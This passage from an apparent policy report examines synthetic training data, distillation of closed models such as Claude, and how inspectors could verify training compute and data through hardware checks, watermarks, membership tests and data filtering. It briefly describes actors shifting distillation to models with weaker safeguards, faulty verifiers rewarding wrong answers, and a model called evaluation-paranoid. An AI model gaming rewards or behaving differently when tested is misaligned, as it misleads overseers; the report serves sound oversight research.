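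Rewriting doesn't need a strong generator. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026), Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues generated over a trillion tokens and found no further benefit from generators with more than a billion parameters. *BeyondWeb* (2025), which describes the approach that DatologyAI built on, reports that a better rewriting model doesn't reliably produce better data, though it says good results are difficult to get. Writing new solutions requires a more capable generator, because it has to be able to solve a fair share of the problems.

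Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, compared with six for training on one:

generation compute ≈ 2 × parameters of the generator × tokens generated

Ten trillion tokens from a generator with 1 billion parameters would therefore take about 2 × 10²² FLOP, and from one with 32 billion parameters about 6.4 × 10²³. The largest K2-Horizon model uses 23.6 billion parameters for each token and was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens, which comes to 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Generating the data would add about 1% to that with the smaller generator and 30% with the larger one. The actual compute needed is higher because the generator also has to read the source documents, some of its output is useless, and chips run less efficiently when generating text than when training.

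### How much of it developers use

Frontier companies rarely publish the make-up of their training data, so the best figures come from developers somewhat behind them. One of these, the Korean company Upstage, reports in its *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) that good Korean text is scarce and that it used open models to generate more.

| Models | Pretraining text | Synthetic text |
|---|---|---|
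| K2-Horizon | 15.1 trillion tokens for the largest model, 22 trillion for four others | About 10 trillion tokens |
| Trinity Large | 17 trillion tokens, drawn from a mix of 20 trillion | More than 8 trillion tokens generated for the Trinity data |
| Solar Open | About 19.7 trillion tokens | 4.5 trillion tokens generated by the team, and a synthetic share of up to 64% in later phases |

A developer can get some of its synthetic text from others. NVIDIA published large web datasets in 2025, and about three quarters of the tokens that the K2-Horizon team kept from them were rewrites, translations and question-and-answer pairs. NVIDIA has since released more specialised collections. According to *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), adding NVIDIA's synthetic legal texts to a smaller model's pretraining data raised its average score on a set of legal tests from 64.6 to 74.7.

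Large models still seem to benefit from a broad range of web text. The K2-Horizon team compared three data mixtures. In models with 1.5 billion parameters, a mixture with extra mathematics and instruction-style examples scored 40.5 on average, against 36.6 for one with more web text. But the team used scaling laws to predict that the web-heavy mixture would lead by 57.4 to 55.1 at 31 billion parameters, and chose that mixture. The prediction was for models about twenty times larger than any the team had tested. The "web" category also included some rewritten text, so the comparison doesn't cleanly separate human from synthetic text.

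### Model collapse

In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed that quality declines when each model in a series learns from the output of the one before, an effect they called model collapse. Rare material disappears first. Suppose a fact appears in one of every 10,000 documents, and a model writes 10,000 new documents with the same frequencies. There is a 37% chance that none of them contains the fact, in which case a later model trained only on those documents could not learn it.

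The limit this result seemed to set on synthetic data depends heavily on the conditions. *It's All Training* (2026) cites two studies, published the same year as the result, that found ways to avoid collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that it doesn't happen when developers add synthetic text to the human text instead of replacing it. Feng and colleagues found that selecting the better outputs with a good enough check can also prevent it.

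Current practice relies more on mixing and variety than on checking. The K2-Horizon team did not check most of its mathematics solutions against known answers or run the generated code. It reasoned that a solution with a wrong answer may still contain thousands of useful tokens, and that discarding all such solutions would make the data less varied. It removed outputs that looped endlessly or broke off early. The team measured variety by compressing the data, since repetitive text shrinks more. One of its main collections compressed almost as little as natural text, while an earlier version made without retrieved documents or varied settings compressed noticeably more.

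Collapse is still a danger for narrower methods. *It's All Training* reports that Microsoft's Phi-1.5, a small model trained mostly on synthetic textbooks, matched much larger ones on tests, but that relying on a single kind of text made such models vulnerable to a loss of variety. Later Phi models included web data again. A government therefore shouldn't count on collapse to stop a developer that already has a large store of human text, as any developer with access to public web archives does.

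### Tasks that a program can check

Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks doesn't require anyone to write example answers. *ReSyn* (2026) describes the usual procedure. The developer pairs each question with a verifier, a program that checks whether an answer is correct. The model makes several attempts, and the verifier scores each one 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. Training then adjusts the model's weights to make the successful attempts more likely and the failures less likely. The attempts are the training data, and the model produces new ones as it improves.

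Models can also create the tasks, often cheaply. *GUI-GENESIS* (2026) reports generating 1,118 practice environments, in which a model learns to operate imitation apps, for $302 in total. About 83% passed the system's own checks. *CrossEnv* (2026) combined 100 environments into 51,566 candidate tasks, using about 4,000 tokens for each, although not every candidate was used in training.

Attempting the tasks takes much more compute than inventing them. According to *DUET* (2026), a single training step can involve hundreds of thousands of generated tokens, and generating attempts uses the largest share of the compute. But developers can generate far fewer tokens. In tests on a model with 1.7 billion parameters, the DUET method outperformed competing methods while using half as many. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that dividing the same budget carefully rather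 than naively among environments, tasks and attempts raised success on unseen tasks by 8.3 percentage points.

This method depends heavily on the starting model. If a model solves a task with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With 16 attempts at a task, a model that succeeds 10% of the time has an 81% chance of at least one success to learn from, while a model that succeeds 0.1% of the time has a 1.6% chance. If each model has 32 billion parameters and each attempt takes 10,000 tokens, an H100 running at full speed would need about six seconds per success for the stronger model and about 11 minutes for the weaker one. Tasks can also be too easy, because a model learns little from a question it always gets right. *KARL* (2026) therefore discards tasks that the model solves nearly every time or almost never.

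A developer can improve a weak model by first training it on a stronger model's output. *DRTriton* (2026) describes training a model to write specialised programs for AI chips. Most of the model's early attempts would not have run, so before starting reinforcement learning, the researchers trained it on 2,026 programs that were written by DeepSeek-R1 or GPT-5.2 and passed every check. A company can also build on another developer's entire model. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the American coding company Cursor built on Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese developer Moonshot.

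The checks must also be sound. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) found that models trained in verified synthetic web environments did better on tasks outside their training environments than models trained in unverified ones. A faulty verifier can reward a wrong answer thousands of times, which does more harm than a few mistakes scattered through pretraining text.

### Whether control of compute is enough

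If developers can turn compute into data, a government might only need to control compute. A developer cut off from human data would have to generate its own, and a limit on its chips would limit how much it could generate. This is largely true of reinforcement learning on hard but checkable tasks. Attempting these tasks takes a lot of compute, and a developer with more chips can make more attempts or use a larger model that succeeds more often.

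It is wrong for rewritten text, because generating it takes too little compute for a chip limit to matter. The 757 H100s that a foreign data centre may provide to Chinese companies without a licence could generate ten trillion tokens with a one-billion-parameter model in about 19 hours, at the 40% of full speed assumed earlier. At a tenth of that speed, it would take about eight days.

A developer may also be able to use synthetic data that someone else has already generated. The K2-Horizon team has released most of its synthetic pretraining data for anyone to download, as part of a 21.6-terabyte collection. Making that data took a great deal of compute, but limiting a downloader's chips has no effect on work another organisation has already done.

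Compute can't supply facts that nobody has given the model. *It's All Training* describes SYNTH, a dataset of almost 80 billion tokens generated from about 58,000 Wikipedia articles. A model with 600 million parameters trained only on SYNTH came within five percentage points of a similar-sized Qwen3 model on multiple-choice tests, after training on at most one-eightieth as many tokens. But it did much worse on tests that reward broad knowledge of the web, which SYNTH's creators attribute to the limited set of sources. Compute also can't supply the contents of unpublished archives or the results of experiments. A program can check a proof using only the proof itself, but someone has to run an experiment to learn its result. AlphaFold 2 learned from protein structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring, and extra chips could not have produced those measurements.

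Many useful tasks also have no automatic check. A program can test whether code runs, but not whether a legal strategy is wise or a treatment will help a patient over ten years. Researchers are trying to extend checking to such work. *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (2026) had a model extract keywords and key points from reference answers, so that a program could look for them in new answers, at an estimated cost of $21. The method makes some open-ended writing easier to score, but it needs good reference answers, and a bad argument can still contain the expected keywords.

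Developers can instead ask a stronger model to judge the answers, but the results are only as good as its judgements, and the developer then depends on the model's provider. Controlling compute therefore also limits access to data most effectively in mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check. A government that wants to withhold private records, measurements of the physical world or expert judgement still has to control that data directly.

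### Answers from another company's model

In distillation, a developer sends questions to a more capable "teacher" model, saves the answers, removes the poor ones and trains a "student" model to produce similar answers. The student also learns from the teacher's reasoning if that reasoning is visible. The developer needs a student good enough to learn from the examples, but not the chips or research that produced the teacher.

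Much distillation is uncontroversial. Companies use it to make cheaper versions of their own models, and many teacher models are open models whose owners permit it. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), on a Korean model trained on 8.2 trillion tokens, describes using stronger open models to generate new data. The K2-Horizon team used the Chinese models Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash as teachers in fine-tuning. The dispute is over distilling closed models when the companies that sell access to them forbid customers to train competitors on their answers.

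Even a small number of a model's answers can be worth collecting to train another model. Khaleej Times' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one 2024 case, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had another OpenAI model translate them, and trained a version of Alibaba's Qwen on the resulting 10,750 bilingual examples. The researchers warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

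A closed model's answers are easier to control than most data until someone collects them. Only a few companies have frontier models, and each keeps records of its customers' requests and can refuse service to any of them. But a company has to give out answers to earn money from its model, and every answer is a small piece of training data that a customer can save and sell without the company's knowledge.

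### Anthropic's reports and the replies

The most detailed public accusations of distillation come from Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude. In February, its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed over 16 million exchanges with Claude to three Chinese developers, which used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September, its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gave counts for five companies that add up to nearly 190 million exchanges. The figures are Anthropic's own attributions, and they cover periods of different lengths.

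| Company | February report | September report | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | 151 million | May to July 2026 |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July 2026 |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not named | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not named | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
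| MiniMax | 13 million | Named without a count | |

The September report also accuses SenseTime of paying data vendors for records of other people's conversations with Claude. Anthropic says that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Xiaomi fed their own customers' conversations into Claude, including some that contained names, company data and working passwords. One of these customers appeared to be connected to the Chinese military.

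Anthropic says it is highly confident that it has identified these companies correctly, but outsiders can't examine the account and network records it relied on. Its claims have some support from the US government. Two days before the September report, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies of systematically extracting capabilities from American models since 2024, according to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026). Anthropic's reports name all of them except StepFun. The agencies did not name Xiaomi or SenseTime.

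Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when the Chinese state newspaper Global Times covered an earlier Anthropic accusation in June. The article, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a SenseTime research institute, who called distillation common practice and accused Anthropic of trying to hold back Chinese competitors. Chinese officials have said more than the companies. The Commerce Ministry said the US government's accusations had no basis in fact or law, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026). When a reporter asked about the September report, a Foreign Ministry spokeswoman said she did not know the details but that China opposed attempts to smear it, according to HK01's *Anthropic指中國AI公司蒸餾攻擊 敏感資料也送交 北京反駁報告*.

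Anthropic has commercial and political reasons to press the issue. It competes with the companies it accuses, and cheaper models with similar abilities would take its customers. It has long supported export controls on chips, and it argues that distillation makes those controls look less effective than they are. In a June letter to two senators, it asked Congress to penalise the Chinese developers, close gaps in the chip controls and make it easier for American companies to share information about threats. Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba* reports that music publishers are suing Anthropic for training Claude on lyrics without a licence, which the company defends as fair use. All this is a reason to want someone else to check Anthropic's evidence, though it doesn't make the company's counts wrong.

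The number of answers collected is easier to establish than how much they helped. An American official told Reuters that Washington sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, listing distillation as one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms and data. Anthropic says its own experiments produced large gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. IAPS, a think tank, favours government action, but its memo *AI Distillation Attacks* acknowledges that a teacher model's answers don't always improve a student model and may not help with reinforcement learning. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures do not measure how much distillation contributes to China's AI sector as a whole.

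### What 151 million exchanges amount to

Anthropic has not published the length of the exchanges it attributes to Alibaba. If they averaged 2,000 tokens, they would total about 300 billion. That is less than 1% of the 36 trillion tokens Alibaba used to pretrain Qwen3, but close to the 330 billion used for supervised fine-tuning (training on worked examples) of the largest K2-Horizon model. By that comparison, the exchanges would be enough for one entire stage of a large model's post-training.

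Training on them takes little compute. The figures in the table are for a student the size of the largest K2-Horizon model, which uses 23.6 billion parameters for each token, assuming it is trained on 757 H100s running at 40% of full speed.

| Training data | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Time on 757 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled exchanges | 0.3 trillion | 4.3 × 10²² | 40 hours |
| Pretraining corpus of K2-Horizon's largest model | 15.1 trillion | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | 82 days |

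The figures in each row would change in proportion to the number of tokens per exchange. Long programming sessions can far exceed 2,000 tokens, and at 10,000 tokens each, the exchanges would take eight days to train on. But Alibaba may have discarded many of the exchanges as duplicates or failures.

The teacher's owner also supplies a lot of compute. Anthropic doesn't disclose the size of its models, but if Claude used 100 billion parameters for each token, processing 300 billion tokens would take about 6 × 10²² FLOP. That is more than the student would need to train on those tokens. Distillation therefore lets a developer make some use of chips it could not legally buy, and benefit from the much larger training run that produced the teacher.

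Anthropic argues that distillation strengthens the case for export controls because extracting answers on this scale requires advanced chips. The example suggests that the distillation itself depends little on them. Sending questions takes very little computing power, and 40 hours on a cluster small enough to escape the November rule isn't much of an obstacle. Chips matter more for pretraining the student beforehand and improving it afterwards through reinforcement learning, and a developer can skip the pretraining by starting from an open model.

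### Defences

Companies that sell access to models can make distillation harder. Anthropic monitors accounts for unusual patterns, runs classifiers that look for attempts to extract training data, and tries to trace groups of accounts to a single organisation so that it can ban them together. It also requires some customers to prove their identity, and it shows a summary of Claude's reasoning instead of the full text, which makes saved answers less useful for training. The summaries presumably disadvantage honest customers too, who see less of how the model reached its answer.

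It is hard to tell how well these measures work. The number of exchanges Anthropic attributed to Chinese developers rose more than tenfold between its two reports, but that could reflect more distillation, better detection or both. One case in the September report suggests that protecting one model strongly mainly shifts distillation to less protected models. Anthropic says Zhipu gave up trying to learn cybersecurity skills from Claude Fable, Anthropic's best-protected general-release model, and turned to an older Claude model and a competitor's model because it judged their safeguards weaker.

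That is an argument for common standards. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have agreed to share information about distillation, though Anthropic believes antitrust law limits what they can tell each other. IAPS wants the US standards agency NIST to develop minimum defences for the whole industry, including smaller companies and the cloud services that resell access. These defences would resemble the customer checks proposed for vendors of expert data, with the advantage that model companies already see every request. They would still not cover buyers of resold conversations.

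IAPS also proposes penalties, because it thinks developers have little reason to stop if they risk only losing their accounts. The US government could freeze the assets of companies that steal trade secrets, although treating a model's answers as a trade secret would be legally new. It could also put the companies on the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods and technology, and BIS would normally refuse those licences. The main punishment for taking data would then be losing access to hardware, and the US government already restricts much of the hardware these companies want most.

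## What an inspector can measure: chips and datasets compared

A limit on compute or data only works if someone can tell whether developers obey it. An inspector can usually estimate a model's training compute to within a factor of two, even from incomplete records. No comparable method exists for finding out what data the model was trained on unless the developer cooperates.

### Estimating training compute

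*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission, describes two ways to estimate training compute. One is the formula given earlier, six operations per parameter for each training token, which gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. A more detailed calculation that accounts for the very long texts in part of the training gives 4.06 × 10²⁵, only about 6% more.

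The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × training time × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that chips reach in practice, typically 20% to 60% for language models. The 16,384 H100s that Meta used would need about 68 days to perform 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations at 40% utilisation, 45 days at 60% and 136 days at 20%. If the developer logged six months of training at 40%, the inspector would have good reason to ask what else the cluster had been computing.

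The two methods use different records, so each is a check on the other. Erben and colleagues report that the two estimates differ by at most a factor of two, even when some inputs are guesses, and would treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence that a developer had broken the rules. A developer could still falsify both sets of records consistently, but a third estimate, based on electricity use, would make that harder.

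The European Commission accepts either method of estimating training compute if the result is accurate to within 30%, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). A developer with complete logs should be able to meet that standard, but an outsider who has to guess the chip utilisation often couldn't.

The hardware method also misses computation on other companies' chips. For example, if a developer distils another company's closed model, that model's computation appears in the other company's records rather than the developer's.

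### Evidence from outside the company

An inspector can calculate an upper limit on a cloud customer's training compute by multiplying the speed of the rented chips by the rental time in the cloud company's records. The actual figure may be lower because the customer may have used the chips for other work too. This method is little help with developers that own their data centres. A European inspector would also often need foreign cooperation, because about 75% of data centres are outside Europe.

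Software can help distinguish AI training from other work using data on power use, network traffic and how busy the chips are. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. Even that accuracy could produce many false alarms. If a classifier is wrong 5% of the time in both directions, and one job in a hundred is AI training, it will flag about five other jobs for every training job it catches. No one has systematically tested how well these classifiers work when a customer is trying to fool them.

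Purchase records can show who bought large numbers of chips, and some companies announce their purchases, as Meta did with 350,000 H100s. The records become less reliable once buyers resell or move the chips. For example, Nvidia failed to account for 50,000 of Megaspeed's processors.

Satellite images can reveal clusters that nobody has declared. AI data centres produce so much heat that most have rows of cooling units on the roof or beside the building. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how its researchers count the units and their fans, estimate how much heat they can remove, and use that to estimate the power of the computers inside. They then divide by the power each chip and its supporting equipment need to estimate the number of chips. For a Google building in Omaha with seven cooling towers, they estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit.

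Epoch AI expects its estimates of computer power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. Larger mistakes happen when researchers misidentify the equipment. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, they mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, an unrealistic figure for a building of that size. Some Amazon data centres have no obvious external cooling. Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 46% of the world's AI compute in December 2026, with a 90% chance that the true share was between 30% and 79%.

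An outsider who counts the chips correctly may still not know who is using them or what for. Power readings are also ambiguous, because climate simulations and other scientific computing can draw as much power as AI training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no published study of how often inspectors using power readings would mistake such work for AI training. All of these methods work less well when training is spread over many sites.

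An inspector could also use scaling laws to estimate a finished model's training compute from its test scores. Efficiency gains make this estimate unreliable, since a model with good scores may have had better data instead of more compute.

### What chips could report themselves

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* sorts 20 mechanisms for monitoring, verifying and enforcing rules on AI hardware by how close they are to use. Those most relevant to an inspector are:

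| Readiness | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Cloud records, workload classifiers in cooperative clouds, rough power monitoring, trade data, physical inspections |
| Near term | Identity checks on cloud customers, chip registers, software that checks a chip's location |
| Needs research | Tamper-resistant counters of a chip's operations, secure reports on a whole training run, proof of training data |
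| Speculative | Training runs that cannot start until several parties have approved them cryptographically |

Location checks are the most promising of the near-term group. A server sends a chip a coded challenge and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby. A network of several dozen servers would be enough and would cost an estimated total of under $1 million over several years. These checks could reveal smuggled chips, but not what anyone was training on them.

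A counter inside each chip would measure compute more directly. The H100 already has performance counters, but Nvidia built them for debugging, not to stop an owner from falsifying the total. Secure counters would take an estimated 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough, so if work started now, inspectors could use them in 2032 at the earliest.

Some chips can also run work in a protected area and sign a statement about that work. An inspector could then confirm, for example, that a developer had left a certain dataset out of training, without seeing the data. According to the taxonomy, published in April 2026, existing versions of this feature don't support work split across many accelerators, as frontier training always is.

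Chips may not need perfect protection against tampering. A government could take apart and alter a few chips in a laboratory, but doing the same to thousands would be very expensive. The taxonomy therefore recommends hardware that reveals tampering, so that inspectors could look for signs of it as nuclear inspectors do.

### Sixty terabytes and 170 megawatts

xAI's cluster in Memphis was the first installation to reach 100,000 H100s, in July 2024. An estimate cited earlier was that 20,000 H100s draw more than 25 megawatts before networking, storage and cooling, so 100,000 would need at least 125 megawatts. Epoch AI adds 14% for other computing equipment and a further 20% to 40% for cooling and power losses, which brings the total to between 170 and 200 megawatts.

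A dataset of 15 trillion tokens, at about four bytes per token, takes up 60 terabytes. Two or three of the largest hard drives on sale could hold it, and each would draw about ten watts.

| What the inspector is looking for | Size |
|---|---|
| 100,000 H100s | 170 to 200 megawatts |
| 757 H100s, the limit for Chinese customers under the November rule | 1.3 to 1.5 megawatts |
| 15 trillion tokens of pretraining text | 60 terabytes |
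| 151 million distilled exchanges of 2,000 tokens each | 1.2 terabytes |
| 5,000 expert-written tasks of 1,000 tokens each | 20 megabytes |

Small clusters are much harder to find than large ones. Epoch AI says it may be missing many data centres below 100 megawatts, and the second cluster in the table would use about 1 megawatt. Datasets are hard to find at any size, because the expert-written tasks would fit in an email attachment and even the pretraining text would fit on drives in a briefcase. An inspector therefore has to rely on what the developer discloses or on traces the data leaves in the model.

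### What developers have to disclose

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The Commission's July 2025 template covers the main datasets, the web domains that supplied the most text, and any use of customers' data or synthetic data. California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers to post a similar summary on their websites, describing where the data came from, roughly how much there is, whether it includes copyrighted or personal material, and whether they used synthetic data.

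A publisher could use these summaries to learn whether a developer crawled its site, but they don't list individual documents. A developer could complete one honestly without revealing that its data included a few thousand papers on dangerous viruses. Readers also can't work out a summary's error rate, because they can't compare it with the dataset.

European regulators can ask for more information than the public sees. According to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, their powers to demand information, test models and impose fines were due to begin on 2 August 2026. Developers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Fines this large make it riskier for developers to give false information, but regulators still have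 to detect it.

### Markers planted in documents

The canary tokens that Hausenloy and colleagues propose have a well-known precedent. In 2022 the creators of BIG-bench, a collection of tests for language models, put a long string of random characters in their files so that developers could search for it and leave those files out of training. They wanted to keep models from learning the answers in advance.

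*Reasons to care about canary strings* reports that several models, including Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, can reproduce the BIG-bench canary string. No model could guess the string, so their training data must have included some text containing it. That text may not have been the tests themselves, because articles and discussions about BIG-bench also contain the string. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* concludes that Google probably trained on a broad range of test data. A commenter with direct knowledge of Gemini replied that Google removes test questions by searching for the questions themselves, whether or not a marker is present.

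A model can learn something about a marker without being able to reproduce it, and a statistical test can detect this. Wei, Wang and Jia (2024), in *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, propose that an owner add a random string to many documents before publishing them. To test a model, the owner measures how well it predicts that string compared with many unpublished random strings. If the model hasn't seen the documents, it should predict the published string no better than the others. An owner who reports a match only when the model predicts the published string better than 99% of the others will wrongly accuse a developer at most 1% of the time.

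Wei and colleagues tested a large model, the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM, using random-looking codes already in its training data. They could reliably detect codes that appeared at least 90 times. A data owner would therefore need to mark a whole collection, not a single document. The owner would also need the probabilities the model gives to each token, which companies with closed models often withhold.

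Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang (2026), in *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection*, avoid that problem by hiding the marker in ordinary words. They choose 250 pairs of common words at random and lightly edit the text so that the words in each pair appear together more often. They then have the suspect model write 20,000 short passages and check whether the paired words also appear together more often there. The test detected the marker in 58 of 60 trials, with a false-positive rate of at most 5%. It still detected the marker when marked text made up less than 5% of the training tokens.

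The result is strong, but it covers only fine-tuning of models with up to 9 billion parameters. Nobody has shown that the behavior would survive in a frontier model pretrained on trillions of other tokens. Markers also can't help with text that developers collected before the owner added them, and that includes most of the public web.

### Testing for a particular text

A membership test checks whether a model was trained on a text that has no marker. The simplest version measures how well the model predicts the text, because models are usually better at predicting text they have trained on. But some texts are easy to predict even for a model that hasn't trained on them.

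Stronger tests correct for this by training other models for comparison, some with the text and some without it. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 models to find out how well this can work. They measured, in effect, how often the test ranked a text from the training data above one from outside it, so guessing would score 50%. Under normal training conditions, the best result was 69.9%, for a model with 85 million parameters. For their largest model, with about a billion, it was 55.3%.

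These results used 128 comparison models for each model tested. An inspector doing the same for a frontier model would need to pay for 128 more frontier training runs and might still do little better than guessing.

*Beyond Data Privacy* (2025) reports that tests work better on fine-tuning data. They also work better when a model is trained on the same data more than once. When Hayes and colleagues trained a small model twice on half the data instead of once on all of it, the success rate rose from 62.0% to 74.4%.

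An accusation also needs a known error rate. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that ordinary membership tests can't provide one. To measure how often a test accuses innocent developers, the inspector would have to retrain the same model without the disputed text and see how it behaves. Some researchers instead compare the text with articles written after the model's training ended. But newer articles describe newer events, which alone may make them harder for the model to predict.

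Zhang and colleagues accept three kinds of evidence that a model was trained on a text: markers hidden in the text, long passages that the model reproduces word for word, and random identifiers. For example, a newspaper could add a random nine-digit number to each article. There are a billion such numbers, so if the model was not trained on the article, the chance that the real number is among the thousand it ranks as most likely is one in a million.

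Even sound evidence may not show where the developer got the text. Fan and colleagues found many copies of the wording of New York Times articles on other people's sites. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) points out that text a model never saw may overlap heavily with text it did, while a paraphrase can carry the same information without matching the original. The paraphrase is the bigger problem for an inspector worried about dangerous knowledge, because the model can learn the knowledge without seeing the document the inspector is testing for.

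### Proof of training data

All these tests start with a text the inspector already has. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a way to check a developer's account of its whole dataset. The developer gives the inspector the data, the training code and copies of the model's weights saved at regular points during training. The inspector then checks whether that data could have produced those weights.

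The procedure fixes the order of the training data in advance to prevent the developer from inventing a dataset afterwards. A program calculates a code from the full dataset and uses it to set the model's starting weights and shuffle the data. Changing one character in the dataset would change the code and produce a completely different order.

The inspector then uses the fact that models are unusually good at predicting text they have just learned from. If the developer's account is true, the copy of the model saved straight after each batch of data should predict that batch better, relative to other text, than any other saved copy does. The inspector can check this with 1% of the data, and can repeat any suspicious stretch of training to see whether it produces nearly the same weights.

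Choi and colleagues tested the method on a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 and found the same memory effect in other models of up to a billion parameters. The method detected invented copies of the weights, accounts that joined two different training runs, and cases where the developer had skipped some of the data it claimed to have used.

Undeclared extra data is harder to catch, because the inspector can't test the model on text that the developer has hidden. Retraining can reveal it. In one experiment, the researchers added 5% computer code to a single stretch of training, and the retrained weights were noticeably different. But they acknowledge that the method would miss a modest amount of data added in a few places. It also doesn't work for reinforcement learning, where the data doesn't exist until the model produces it.

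The basic checks, which involve no retraining, use about 1.3% of the original training compute. For a run the size of Grok 4's, that would be 6.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about twice what DeepSeek used to train V3. The inspector would need a large cluster and access to the developer's most valuable secrets. Choi and colleagues call their method an opening proposal, and the 2026 taxonomy still lists proof of training as needing research.

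Compute accounting can help check a dataset's size, since every extra token takes computation. An inspector who knows the model's size and the compute used can calculate the number of tokens. But the 30% error that the European Commission allows would leave room for about 4.5 trillion undeclared tokens in a run of 15 trillion. A set of 5,000 dangerous examples, at 1,000 tokens each, would be about a millionth of that undeclared amount. An inspector is unlikely to find a set that small by measuring chips or testing the finished model. Searching the dataset before training starts would offer a better chance, provided the developer hands over all of it.

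## Removing chosen data to block chosen capabilities

Searching a dataset for dangerous material is only worthwhile if leaving that material out makes the model less dangerous. If it does, developers can target a specific capability by removing data, which they can't do by limiting chips. Leaving virology out of the training data might make a model worse at virology and little else, while cutting compute by nine-tenths makes it worse at everything.

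In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) tested data filtering on models that fill in missing parts of protein sequences, much as text models predict missing words. They trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters with and without viral proteins, and measured how well each predicted the effects of mutations. For non-viral proteins, the largest models improved on the smallest by the same amount with either dataset, but for viral proteins, the models trained without them improved only about 36% as much as the models trained with them, with a margin of error from 13% to 60%.

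### From word lists to single tokens

The simplest filter is a list of words. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) had a language model extract key terms from 24,453 documents on subjects close to biological weapons, then flagged any training document that contained at least two of the terms. The list cleared almost 92% of documents with very little compute, but it also flagged harmless ones, such as public-health advice about coughing that mentions pathogens. A classifier, a small model trained partly on expert-labelled examples, could then check the flagged documents and clear the harmless ones. In the last stage of pretraining, adding the classifier cut the share of documents removed from 9.4% to 5.0%. It used less than 1% of the compute needed to train the main model.

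*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) compared six ways of finding text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Using Claude 3.5 Sonnet to check each document gave the best results on a test set, but running it over a whole pretraining dataset would have cost too much. A much smaller model trained for the task did nearly as well. However, the test set was a poor guide to how filtering would affect a trained model. When the team added Sonnet as a second check on the small model's choices, the combined filter didn't reduce the trained model's knowledge of weapons at all. The researchers suspect that their model-written test documents were too unlike real web pages.

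A document filter has to keep or discard a whole page, even if only one sentence is a problem. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. They chose medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject, because the models they could train would have too little knowledge of weapons to test. To label examples, they used a tool that splits a larger model's internal activity into features. They picked 600 features related to medicine, marked the tokens that strongly activated them, and trained a small classifier on those labels. The classifier uses the text on both sides of a token, because "virus" may refer to a disease or to a computer program. During pretraining, they either ignored the marked tokens when updating the main model's weights or replaced them with a blank.

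### What the models lose

All three teams compared models trained on filtered data with matching models trained on unfiltered data.

| | Model size | Data removed | Effect on the target ability | Effect on other abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion parameters | 8.4% of documents in the main stage, 5.0% or 9.4% in the last | Chance level on weapons-related biology when the model sees no answer options | No loss outside biology |
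| Chen and colleagues | "Medium" | Not published | From 33.7% to 30.8% on weapons questions, where guessing scores 25% | No significant loss |
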